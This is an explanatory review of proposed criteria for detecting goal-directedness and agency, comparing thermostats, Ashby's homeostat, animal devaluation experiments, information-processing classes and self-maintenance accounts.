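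The same broken thermostat can score higher in a colder climate. A heater that is stuck on takes the right action whenever the reading is cold. If half the readings are cold, it scores zero for keeping the room in range, as in the earlier calculation. If four readings in five are cold, it scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. In a house where every reading is cold, it scores 0.69 and is indistinguishable from a working thermostat.

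Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its familiar environment. An observer sees the agent's decisions, their consequences and the utility it receives. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the observer tries to predict which treatment it would choose if another drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at one value.

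They construct two models that agree completely on the original patients. Under one, fixing the blood pressure would give a good outcome to 20% of patients on the first treatment and 80% on the second. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so an observer who knows exactly what it is trying to achieve still can't tell which treatment it would choose.

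Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after this kind of intervention. Roughly speaking, ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. A high goal-directedness score therefore supports predictions about familiar situations much better than predictions about unfamiliar ones.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring a system under deliberate changes to its world might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. The rock in the pipe shows why it might help. If someone tries the rock in 1,000 pipes, one of each possible size, it stops the water in only one. That is no better than choosing a size at random, so its score falls from 6.9 nats to zero.

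## Changing what an action leads to or what its outcome is worth

Kenton and colleagues base their whole criterion on trials like moving the rock from pipe to pipe. They ask whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, so its record of success or failure doesn't affect whether it passes.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the criterion with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is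 0.30.

The best choice depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| Probability of slipping | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left if only one of the probabilities changes, but keep turning right if both do, because the changes cancel out. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do as well with the original probabilities but would never switch.

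The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish two types of variable. Ordinary variables are the events of a single trial, such as the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on other events. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. If someone shoves the mouse to the left on one trial, only an ordinary variable changes, and the mouse can't prepare for it. If the ice stays more slippery for hundreds of trials, the mouse can learn about the change. The experimenter records the mouse's decision rule only after it has finished learning.

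To find out what the decision rule depends on, the experimenter changes one mechanism, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the rule changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow (an "edge" in a causal graph) from that mechanism to the decision rule. The mouse's decision rule has one arrow from the ice and one from the cheese. These arrows run against the order of events, because the mouse chooses before it slips, but how it chooses depends on how likely it is to slip. In a simple chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, no mechanism responds to any other, so the experimenter draws no such arrows and finds no agent.

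An arrow alone doesn't show what the mouse's goal is. To find the goal, the experimenter cuts an outcome off from everything it leads to and checks whether the arrow remains. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring about the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so its arrow remains, and the cheese counts as the goal under the criterion. The experimenter also cuts the choice off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. If the rule changed anyway, it would be responding to something other than the choice's effects, and the choice would not count as a decision.

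This test deals with Scheffler's problem of too many goals better than scoring behaviour does. The thermostat scored the same for temperature as for comfort. But if people were equally comfortable at any temperature, the designers would stop caring what the heater did to the room, which shows that they wanted a warm room only as a means to comfort.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the procedure finds every decision and every goal. Agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. The proof also assumes that only decisions have rules that respond in the way just described. They acknowledge that the procedure may produce false positives unless all the assumptions hold.

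### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

In the thermostat example, crossing the wires is easier than replacing the heater with a cooler. The signal for "heat" now turns the heater off, and the signal for "off" turns it on. The working thermostat's chance of keeping the room in range drops from 1 to 0, and the reversed thermostat's rises from 0 to 1. All four thermostats, including the two stuck ones, behave exactly as before, so none is an agent by this criterion. The working thermostat and the stuck switch scored very differently on predictive success, but they get the same verdict here because neither would change its policy.

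Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, aren't agents by this criterion. Once a policy's parameters are frozen, it doesn't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process does count as an agent, because training in a different maze would have produced a different policy.

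A system can sometimes adapt even when its parameters are frozen. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the causal definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They grade how a system generates actions, how it models what those actions lead to, and how it adapts. They exclude the thermostat because it has no such model and doesn't adapt. They say a language model adapts modestly, because it adjusts to the earlier part of a conversation while its parameters stay the same. A small maze policy with a memory could adapt in a similar way if it used the memory to detect that "left" had started to move it right.

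A training process can also contain more than one agent. In a common design, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions that the critic rates highly. If someone changes what the actions do, the critic's rule changes because its predictions were wrong, while the actor's rule changes only because the critic's ratings have changed. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents, one aiming at accurate predictions and the other at highly rated actions, and neither at reward itself. But if the model leaves out the interactions between the two components, the procedure finds a single agent that aims at reward.

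Kenton and colleagues recommend often including the process that created a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Including this process distinguishes a rock that rolled into a pipe from a plug that a plumber cut to fit, because the plumber would have cut a bigger plug for a wider pipe.

If a device's makers count as part of the system, plugs, doorstops and spoons pass the criterion along with thermostats, so the criterion doesn't show what a thermostat has that a plug lacks. The makers would pass even without the device. Two identical thermostats would also get different verdicts if an engineer had designed one and the other had come together by accident in a scrapyard.

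Including the creation process therefore seems to change the question from whether a device would correct itself to why it has its policy. The second question still matters to someone about to use a frozen policy in a new setting. They need to know what its training rewarded, because the policy may keep pursuing that competently where doing so causes harm, even if it is classed as "not an agent".

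A thermostat could pass even without its makers if it had a bigger table. In the worked example, the outcome can depend on the action in four ways after a given reading: the room ends in range whatever the thermostat does, never, only if it heats, or only if it stays off. Two readings therefore give 16 possible worlds. Suppose the thermostat has a 16-position switch that indicates which world it is in, and a fixed 32-entry table that gives the best action for each world and reading. Where the action makes no difference, the entry is "off". This device adapts to every possible change to the effects of its actions, as long as something sets the switch. It is hard to see why a table with 32 entries should amount to a goal if one with two entries does not.

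Kenton and colleagues require that the system can find out about the change, but they allow any means of informing it, including telling a person in words. The homeostat cannot be told about a change and can detect one only by failing.

### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units, each with a movable magnet on top. The position of each magnet determined a current that went to the other units and pushed their magnets one way or the other. According to Strix Research, each incoming current passed through one control that set its direction and another that set its strength. With some settings, the magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others a small push sent them further and further away. When a magnet strayed too far, a stepping switch kept changing the settings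 at random until the magnets settled.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. Either could keep an aeroplane level if correctly connected to the ailerons, the flaps that control roll. If the connection were reversed, the automatic pilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would continue "to the very end". The homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll became large enough to trigger new settings, it would try one setting after another until the plane was stable. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

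He tested this on the machine with three units in a loop. Magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, magnet 3 moved the same way as magnet 2, and magnet 3 pushed magnet 1 the opposite way, so a downward push on magnet 1 came back as an upward push. Such a loop can be stable only if an odd number of its links reverse the movement. The operator then reversed the link from magnet 2 to magnet 3, making two reversing links, and the magnets ran away. The stepping switch controlled only the link from magnet 1 to magnet 2. By the time the magnets settled, that link had also reversed, making three reversing links.

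In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The system became unstable, then reached new settings that made it stable. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

The thermostat in the worked example can imitate this. Suppose it draws one of the four policies at random, possibly the same one again, whenever the room ends out of range. If someone crosses the wires, the old policy fails at the first step. It then takes four draws on average to get the right policy. Each stuck policy fails after two steps on average, and the one that is always wrong fails after one. Including the first failure, the thermostat takes an average of six steps to draw the right policy, which never fails, so it never draws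 again.

Both the homeostat and the redrawing thermostat pass Kenton and colleagues' criterion, at least in spirit. Their proof assumes optimal responses, whereas the homeostat settles for any stable setting. Passing the homeostat may look too generous, since Ashby himself held that everything new in its behaviour came from randomisation, according to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022). Miehling and colleagues' definition requires a model of outcomes, so the homeostat would fail it because it doesn't predict what a new setting will do.

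Ashby thought that living things adapt in much the same way. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When an experimenter squirts particles of dye at it, it first bends aside, then briefly reverses the current of water, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. Ashby argued that aimless changes can produce adaptation if something rejects the bad ones and keeps the good ones. Reinforcement learning also depends on trial and error. The homeostat differs from a frozen policy mainly because its trial and error happens inside the machine and can always resume. If the difference between a policy and its training process matters, it seems reasonable for the homeostat to pass and the thermostat to fail.

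A pebble on a beach is a more awkward case. The waves roll it about until it lodges where they can't move it. If a storm reshapes the beach, the pebble rolls again and lodges somewhere else. If we treat its resting place as a decision, this "decision" adapts to where the waves are strong, and the pebble looks like an agent whose goal is to avoid being moved. Kenton and colleagues can exclude the pebble by their assumption that only decisions adapt in this way, but this requires knowing which variables are decisions before running a procedure meant to find them. Unlike the pebble, the homeostat has a separate part that detects failure and changes the settings.

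### Devaluation and contingency in rats

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on animals long before the causal definition. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome, two conditions that are tested separately.

Contingency degradation tests for the belief that an action leads to its outcome. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet with probability 0.05 in any second when it presses a lever, and gets nothing when it doesn't press. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets with the same probability in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. The rat still gets pellets after pressing, but pressing no longer makes them more likely. A rat whose pressing depends on what the pressing achieves should press less. This corresponds to changing the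 ice under the mouse.

Outcome devaluation tests for the desire, and corresponds to making the cheese taste bad. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic design. Rats or mice learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then devalue that food for half of the animals, by letting them eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness, and devalue a different food for the other half. Finally, all the animals can press the lever, but it no longer delivers food.

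The food must be withheld in the final stage, because a rat that pressed the lever, received the devalued pellet and then stopped might have learned from the unpleasant result. Without pellets, the rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

After moderate training, animals press less if their food has lost its value, but after extensive training they press about as much as animals whose food has kept its value. Psychologists call this later behaviour a habit. In a 1982 version by Christopher Adams, moderate training meant 100 rewarded presses and extensive training meant 500. The same rat could therefore have passed the test early in training and failed it later, so the result applies to a particular behaviour at a particular time, not to the rat as a whole.

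These tests can also show that an animal is working for a particular food rather than just something to eat. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice could drink for 45 minutes either the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing or another flavour. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had been drinking the flavour they worked for. They drank similar amounts of both flavours, so a difference in hunger can't explain this. Experiments like this could settle some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about how finely to divide a goal, such as which part a mouse would go for if the cheese were separated from its proteins.

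Passing this kind of test is usually a matter of degree. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (2025) reports a devaluation experiment in which 58 people made an average of 354 responses for an outcome that had kept its value and 261 for one that had lost some of it. People clearly have goals, yet they made only about a quarter fewer responses for the devalued outcome. One reason may be that the devaluation was partial, since the average pleasantness rating fell from 3.5 to 2.1.

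### Why some learners fail

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of why an animal might pass or fail. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action, its estimate of the reward that the action brings, and nudges it after every attempt:

value ← value + 0.1 × (reward − value)

After long training with a pellet worth 1, the value of pressing is close to 1. If the pellet becomes worthless while the learner is away from the lever, this value doesn't change, because only pressing changes it. Suppose the learner can either press or groom when the lever returns, and grooming has a value of 0.2. Each unrewarded press multiplies the value of pressing by 0.9, so the learner presses 16 times before that value falls below 0.2. It would do the same if the pellet had kept its value, because no pellets come in either case. The devalued and control groups would therefore behave identically,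 so the learner fails the test.

A model-based learner stores separately that pressing leads to a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. When the pellet becomes worthless, the learner multiplies the probability of getting a pellet by its new value, gets zero, and never presses. A learner that relied on its model early in training and on stored values later would reproduce the pattern seen in rats.

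The devaluation test is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' criterion because it gives the system no chance to learn by failing. They look at a system after it has finished learning about a change, so a model-free learner passes as long as it keeps learning, and so does the homeostat. The devaluation test comes closer to their own informal explanation of agency, in which an agent chooses an action because it expects a certain outcome.

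*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes simulated agents that learned to leave a maze through one exit. After 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training, they changed their behaviour significantly as soon as the goal changed, and agents trained for longer behaved more habitually. However, the experimenters imitated devaluation by switching the agent's goal input from the left exit to the right one. This is easier than a rat's task, since the agent gets the new goal directly and doesn't have to connect a spoiled food with the action that produces it.

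A thermostat with a dial could pass a devaluation test. Turning the dial from 20 °C to 15 °C in effect devalues a room at 20 °C, and the heater turns off at once, without any learning. But the same thermostat never adapts to crossed wires. A very simple device can therefore pass one half of Heyes and Dickinson's proposal and fail the other, and a researcher who ran only the devaluation half would judge it too favourably.

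### Flies with their steering reversed

Experiments on fruit flies have come very close to Ashby's reversed ailerons. *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila* (Heisenberg, Wolf and Brembs, 2001) reviews experiments in which a fly hangs from a sensor that measures how hard it tries to turn. The fly can't turn, so a computer rotates the scene around it instead. Flies tend to steer towards a vertical stripe. When the experimenters reversed the direction in which the stripe moved in response, a fly's attempt to bring it to the front pushed it towards the back, and the fly's corrections made it speed away. Within 45 minutes, every fly had learned to hold the stripe in front.

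In another experiment, mutant flies without most of the brain regions that process vision could keep the scene steady whether the connection was normal or reversed. They apparently sensed how much the scene was moving but not in which direction. Heisenberg and colleagues explain this with a rule: the fly continues whatever brings it closer to the desired state and abandons whatever takes it further away. The homeostat follows nearly the same rule. Intact flies don't search entirely at random. When the experimenters transferred control of the scene from the fly's thrust to its turning, the fly regained control in under a fifth of a second. It needed several seconds after the opposite change, apparently because flies try turning first.

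The flies therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' criterion about as directly as any living system could. A fly can also learn from the effects of its turning when turning changes nothing it sees. If a beam heats the fly whenever it tries to turn right, the fly begins to avoid right turns within seconds, and after a few minutes of training it continues to avoid them with the heat off. But trial-and-error learning alone could explain both results, so they don't show that the fly expects anything from a turn before making it.

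### Bees and crickets that lose their taste for the reward

Devaluation experiments on insects mostly use Pavlovian training, in which a signal precedes food or water whatever the animal does. In *Degradation of an appetitive olfactory memory via devaluation of sugar reward* (2020), Lai, Despouy and colleagues paired an odour with fructose four times and kept only the honey bees that learned to extend their tongues to the odour. Some of these bees then tasted fructose on their antennae just before swallowing quinine, which is bitter and makes bees ill a few hours later. Others got the same fructose and quinine at separate times. About 23 hours after the odour training, only the bees that had received the two together responded less to fructose, and they also responded less to the odour.

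The separate group matters because an earlier experiment, published in 2010, tested its bees too soon. Both groups responded less to the odour 90 minutes after the quinine, probably because all the bees still felt ill. Lai and colleagues waited until the next day, which let them distinguish sickness from a change in what the odour stood for. No bee in the affected group had ever experienced the odour together with quinine.

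Crickets also show the shift to habit. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned to associate an odour with water. Crickets given four pairings on one day no longer preferred the odour after drinking their fill. Those given four pairings a day for three days still went to it when they weren't thirsty. The number of pairings alone doesn't explain this, because crickets given all twelve in one day still responded at least partly to the water's loss of value. Long breaks between sessions seem to be necessary. *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets* reports that crickets that learned an odour in the company of another living cricket also preferred it less after drinking their fill.

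Mizunami proposes a circuit that could produce these results. Early in training, the neurons that drive the response fire only if they receive two signals together, one from the odour and one from neurons that the odour activates only while the cricket still wants water. After extended training, the odour signal alone is enough. Drugs that blocked the second signal stopped the response after short training but had no effect after extended training, as expected under this model.

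If this is right, passing the devaluation test may require little more than a gate with two inputs. A vehicle built to drive towards a certain smell only when its water tank is low would stop responding as soon as someone filled the tank. The cricket also has to learn which odour goes with water, but its result shows that its response depends on the present value of water, as the vehicle's would. Neither Pavlovian result shows that the insect represents what its own action achieves, because in training the reward arrived whether or not it responded.

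### Bumble bees and a ball

A newer experiment does involve an action with a useful effect. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* (2026) describes a study by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues, published on 4 June 2026. The bees first learned that a blue ring on the floor, the "flower", meant a reward. The experimenters then put the flower on the ceiling of an arena. According to KEYT, the arena was about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, with room to walk but not to fly. The bees moved a ball under the flower and so reached it, although nobody had trained them to do this.

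A bee might do this without expecting anything if it kept pushing in whatever direction brought the ball nearer to a flower it could see. The abstract, reproduced by Bownds (2026), reports that bees still succeeded in control tests where the flower was out of sight when they began to move the ball and stayed hidden while they moved it. Bhambore and colleagues conclude that the bees' actions were goal-directed and did not rest on learned associations driven by what they saw along the way. Backyard Brains (2026) adds that the bees failed unless they had already learned both that blue meant a reward and that the ball was harmless to touch.

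These controls make steering by sight an unlikely explanation, and the redrawing thermostat would have had to fail repeatedly before solving the problem. The controls don't show how much the bee understands about the ball. It might expect the ball to serve as a step, or it might bring an object it is holding to a remembered place and climb on it once there. Giving some of the bees a ball too small to reach the flower from would help distinguish these explanations, as would pairing the reward with quinine before the bees first encounter the problem. If a bee moves the ball to get the reward, it should leave the ball where it is after that pairing.

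## Rules about memory, adaptation and self-maintenance

The rival explanations of the bumble bees' success differ over what happens inside the bee. Some criteria depend little on what a system achieves and require it to have a certain internal organisation. One is based on how the system processes information, and others on whether it keeps itself in existence.

### Three classes of information processing

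*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems into three classes by how their output depends on their input. Only systems in the highest class can be agents, though being in that class doesn't guarantee agency.

A Class I system passes its input on, scaled up or down and with some noise:

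R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

Here I is the input, R the output and ε a random error. The gain α may drift over time but never depends on the input. Anyone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input, to within the noise. An ordinary resistor is an example.

A Class II system applies a fixed rule, T, which can filter or distort the input so much that nobody could recover it:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

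Class II systems can also have an internal state that retains traces of past inputs. In a Class III system the rule itself changes, depending on the previous rule and the previous output:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class. For Class I they used a switch that alternates between two gains. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. An internal variable, η, rises with the voltage and otherwise decays, and the resistance is R_off(1 − η) + R_on η. Their Class III device is a memristor that also adjusts the gain and bias (a constant offset) applied to its incoming signal, using slow averages of its own activity. The bias, b, follows the rule

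db/dt = γ(η* − η̄)

where η̄ is the running average of η, η* is a target for it and γ sets the speed of adjustment.

Each device received a regular wave as input, and its output was plotted against that input. The switch's plot stayed on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, so its output depended on its history in an unchanging way. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted. When the wave gradually sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor's gain rose clearly after about 30 seconds, while the ordinary memristor's gain settled at a constant value. An engineer can run these tests on any device with an input and an output without first deciding what its goal might be.

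### Where the classes put a thermostat

Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats under Class II. Engineers use "bang-bang" for any controller that switches fully on or fully off, so the two names usually describe the same device. Perhaps the Class II version has a middle band like McCarthy's, which requires it to store whether the heat is on. The worked thermostat has no such memory, so it belongs in Class I.

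Having no memory is different from having a recoverable input. A thermostat without a band takes the same action at 12 °C and 15 °C, so nobody can recover the temperature from what the heater does. A recoverability test would therefore put it in Class II, even though it has no memory. The thermostat in the worked example has only two possible readings, so an observer can tell from the heater which one it received. If that thermostat is stuck on, the observer can no longer tell, so the test puts the broken device in a higher class than the working one.

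The simulated switch doesn't help settle this. Its gain follows a square wave generated independently of the input, so the switch is more like a heater on a timer than a thermostat. It has no feedback, and none of the equations for the three classes includes an environment that the output could affect.

The adaptive memristor reaches Class III, the highest class, without acting on anything. A generator supplies its signal, and the memristor's current does not affect what the generator sends next. The memristor qualifies partly because of its bias rule, which raises the bias when the average internal state is below target and lowers it when the average is above. The rule works like a thermostat for the device's internal state, with a set point that the designers chose.

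Class III doesn't require the changes to improve anything, either. Suppose a thermostat switches between the working policy and the reversed policy each time it heats. It is in Class III because its rule depends on its own past output, as the equation for G requires. It heats on half its steps under either policy, so in the long run it spends half its time with each, and the room ends in range half the time, no better than with a coin-tosser. The working thermostat never fails, but it is in Class I. A river is also in Class III if rain is the input and the flow of water is the output, because the flow deepens the channel and changes how the next rain runs off.

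These cases show that being in Class III is poor evidence of a goal, but they are not false positives, since Kagan and colleagues never claimed that Class III was sufficient. Whether it is necessary is harder to judge. The thermostat with a 32-entry table could adapt to any change in what its actions do, but it isn't in Class III because the table never changes.

The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on how someone describes the device. The adaptive memristor's gain, bias and running averages all change according to equations whose constants stay the same. If we count these quantities as part of its internal state, the whole device follows one fixed rule and drops to Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor this way. Its resistance keeps changing, but they call its rule fixed because the constants that govern the change stay the same.

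They also place recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input, in Class III. Once training stops, such a network changes only its internal state, so a frozen policy with memory could pass where one without memory would fail. One could respond by assigning slowly changing quantities to the rule and quickly changing ones to the state. This distinction is sensible, but it is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

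### Systems that maintain themselves

The adaptive memristor adjusts itself, but nothing happens to it if the adjustment goes wrong. For another group of theorists this is the decisive lack. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, start from the ordinary idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient:

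- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits from the warmth but isn't the one acting.
- Normativity: the system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors don't answer to any norm of the person's.

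The condition of asymmetry proved hard to state. Requiring an agent to supply the energy for its actions fails for a gliding bird, which was also a problem case for Rosenblueth and colleagues. Statistical measures of who influences whom can barely distinguish a diver from someone falling off a cliff, because gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for requiring only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. The bird does this by moving its wings slightly, and the diver by jumping.

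They then define the kind of organisation that would produce all three properties as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system must also change its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Its norms come from this need for maintenance, because some changes keep the network going and others end it.

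This definition excludes the marble in a bowl, a counterexample to many versions of the persistence criterion. The marble is in equilibrium at the bottom and stays there without doing anything, whereas a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) accordingly describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria.

López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four conditions that earlier accounts tended to merge. They use "constraint" to mean a relatively lasting structure, such as an enzyme or a membrane, that channels faster processes.

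| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the constraints it depends on, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | An orderly flow that does not maintain its own constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it in existence | Pursuing a goal assigned from outside, or settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Changes its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what may happen | Fixed feedback over variables that somebody else chose |
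| Open-endedness | Remakes the range of things it can sense, do or need | Adjusting settings within a fixed range |

López-Díaz and Gershenson define "goal-directedness" more narrowly than usual, because their definition requires self-maintenance. They also deny that every system meets the conditions in the same order. For example, they don't consider synthetic polymer vesicles full agents, even though chemists have made some that grow and reproduce.

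### A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a bacterium

Of the four systems in the table, Barandiaran and colleagues published a verdict only on the bacterium. The first three columns show whether each system meets their conditions, and the last shows whether it is autonomous as López-Díaz and Gershenson use the term.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norm of its own | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
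| Candle flame | arguably | no | arguably | no |
| Hurricane | arguably | no | arguably | no |
| Thermostat | no | only if we treat it as an individual | no | no |
| Bacterium following sugar | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The flame seems to satisfy the first half of the definition, because each of its processes depends on another and stops without it. Its heat melts the wax, the wax climbs the wick and vaporises, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. The flame fails the second half because, when air or wax runs short, it shrinks but does nothing different that would bring it more. The rising gas does draw in air, but it always does this as part of burning. *Living systems* observes that nobody says a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence.

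López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude the flame at an earlier stage, because it doesn't produce or repair the constraints that sustain it, such as the wick it burns. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, likewise contrast simple structures that last only while energy flows through them, such as vortices, with living systems that make their own parts. They acknowledge in a note that this point is open to debate.

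A hurricane draws heat from warm sea water, and its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it. It can last for weeks and recover from disturbances that would destroy a flame. But the surrounding winds largely determine its path and may carry it over land, where it dies, even if there is warm water in the other direction. It also stirs up cold water from below, which weakens it. It therefore fails the test for the same reason as the flame, despite its size and persistence.

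According to Antikythera's *Survival*, a bacterium can only "run" forwards or "tumble", which leaves it facing in a random direction, and it tumbles more often when the food concentration is falling. Suppose its runs last two seconds on average when the concentration is rising and one second when it is falling, and that it is equally likely to head up or down the gradient after each tumble. It then spends two seconds going up for every second going down, so it climbs at a third of its swimming speed. A much smaller difference also works. About 52% of the moves that Lee and McShea filmed went up the gradient, which would require upward runs only about 8% longer than downward ones.

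Those bacteria are a problem for the definition in *Defining Agency* because they were following a chemical they could not digest. The paper counts a system as an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, and the system's changes to that interaction must help to maintain the system. A bacterium following sugar therefore qualifies, but the same bacterium following a useless chemical does not, even though it tumbles by the same rule. Taken literally, the definition excludes actions that fail, while the condition of normativity requires that failure be possible.

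One solution is to require only that the behaviour usually helps. Another comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard's *The interactivist model* (2008), which presents an account of how norms emerge from thermodynamic processes. As López-Díaz and Gershenson summarise the theory, a system that switches between ways of interacting presupposes, each time, that the current one will help to sustain it. A bacterium that keeps swimming up a gradient in effect presupposes that food lies ahead. With the indigestible chemical, this presupposition is false, so the bacterium is making a mistake, which is possible only if it has a norm to violate. The flame makes no such presupposition because it has no alternative way of behaving.

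### Measuring self-repair and anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose testing autonomy by interrupting a constraint and checking whether the system restores it. A bacterium that has lost its flagella, the filaments it swims with, can grow new ones, but a thermostat with a broken sensor stays broken until somebody repairs it.

They also suggest an index for "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into an action. The index is the share of these parts, weighted by importance, that both matter to the system's regulation and are made or maintained by the system. The thermostat has two interpreters, a sensor and a switch. Both matter, but the thermostat neither makes nor maintains them, so its index is zero. If we count a maintenance crew as part of the system, both parts qualify and the index rises to one. Kenton and colleagues' criterion gave a similar result when we counted the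 thermostat's designers as part of the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask investigators to declare the system's boundary in advance and to repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries.

Their measure of anticipation is less convincing. In one version, the score is how much better an observer can predict a system's present action when given its internal variables in addition to its inputs and relevant history. But a bacterium's memory of recent concentrations is determined by its history, apart from chance events inside the cell. An observer who has the full history therefore gains almost nothing from the memory, so the score is close to zero.

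A second version omits the history and tests whether internal variables improve predictions of the system's future viability, and whether disrupting them makes the system regulate itself less well. The bacterium should now score well. A modern thermostat that tracks how fast a room is warming and turns the heater off early should too, if we treat keeping the room within its temperature range as viability. Disrupting its record of the trend would make the room overshoot. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that no single measure is enough, and here the thermostat fails only because it doesn't build or repair itself. For minimal systems, self-repair seems to be the main criterion that excludes machines, and anticipation adds little.

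### Whose norm does a thermostat serve?

One objection is that these rules exclude artefacts by definition. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, come close to excluding them this way. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency a machine appears to have reflects the people who created it. If having a maker is enough to disqualify a thermostat, we can reject it without examining it and learn nothing about how it works.

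The other accounts don't go that far. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions never mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. López-Díaz and Gershenson would accept a synthetic, non-living agent that regenerated its own constraints and had its own norms and anticipation. They exclude a language model on its own because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply or standards of success, but they allow that it could be part of a larger system that did. Conventional machines all fail because of how engineers currently build them.

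Defenders of these rules reply that a norm must belong to the system and not to its user. Suppose a laboratory uses the room to study how food spoils outside the recommended temperature range. The reversed thermostat now works and the ordinary one is faulty, though neither device has changed. Whether a thermostat is working therefore depends on what somebody wants from it. A bacterium with its tumbling rule reversed, by contrast, would swim away from food and starve, whatever anyone wanted. Measures of predictive success could not capture this difference.

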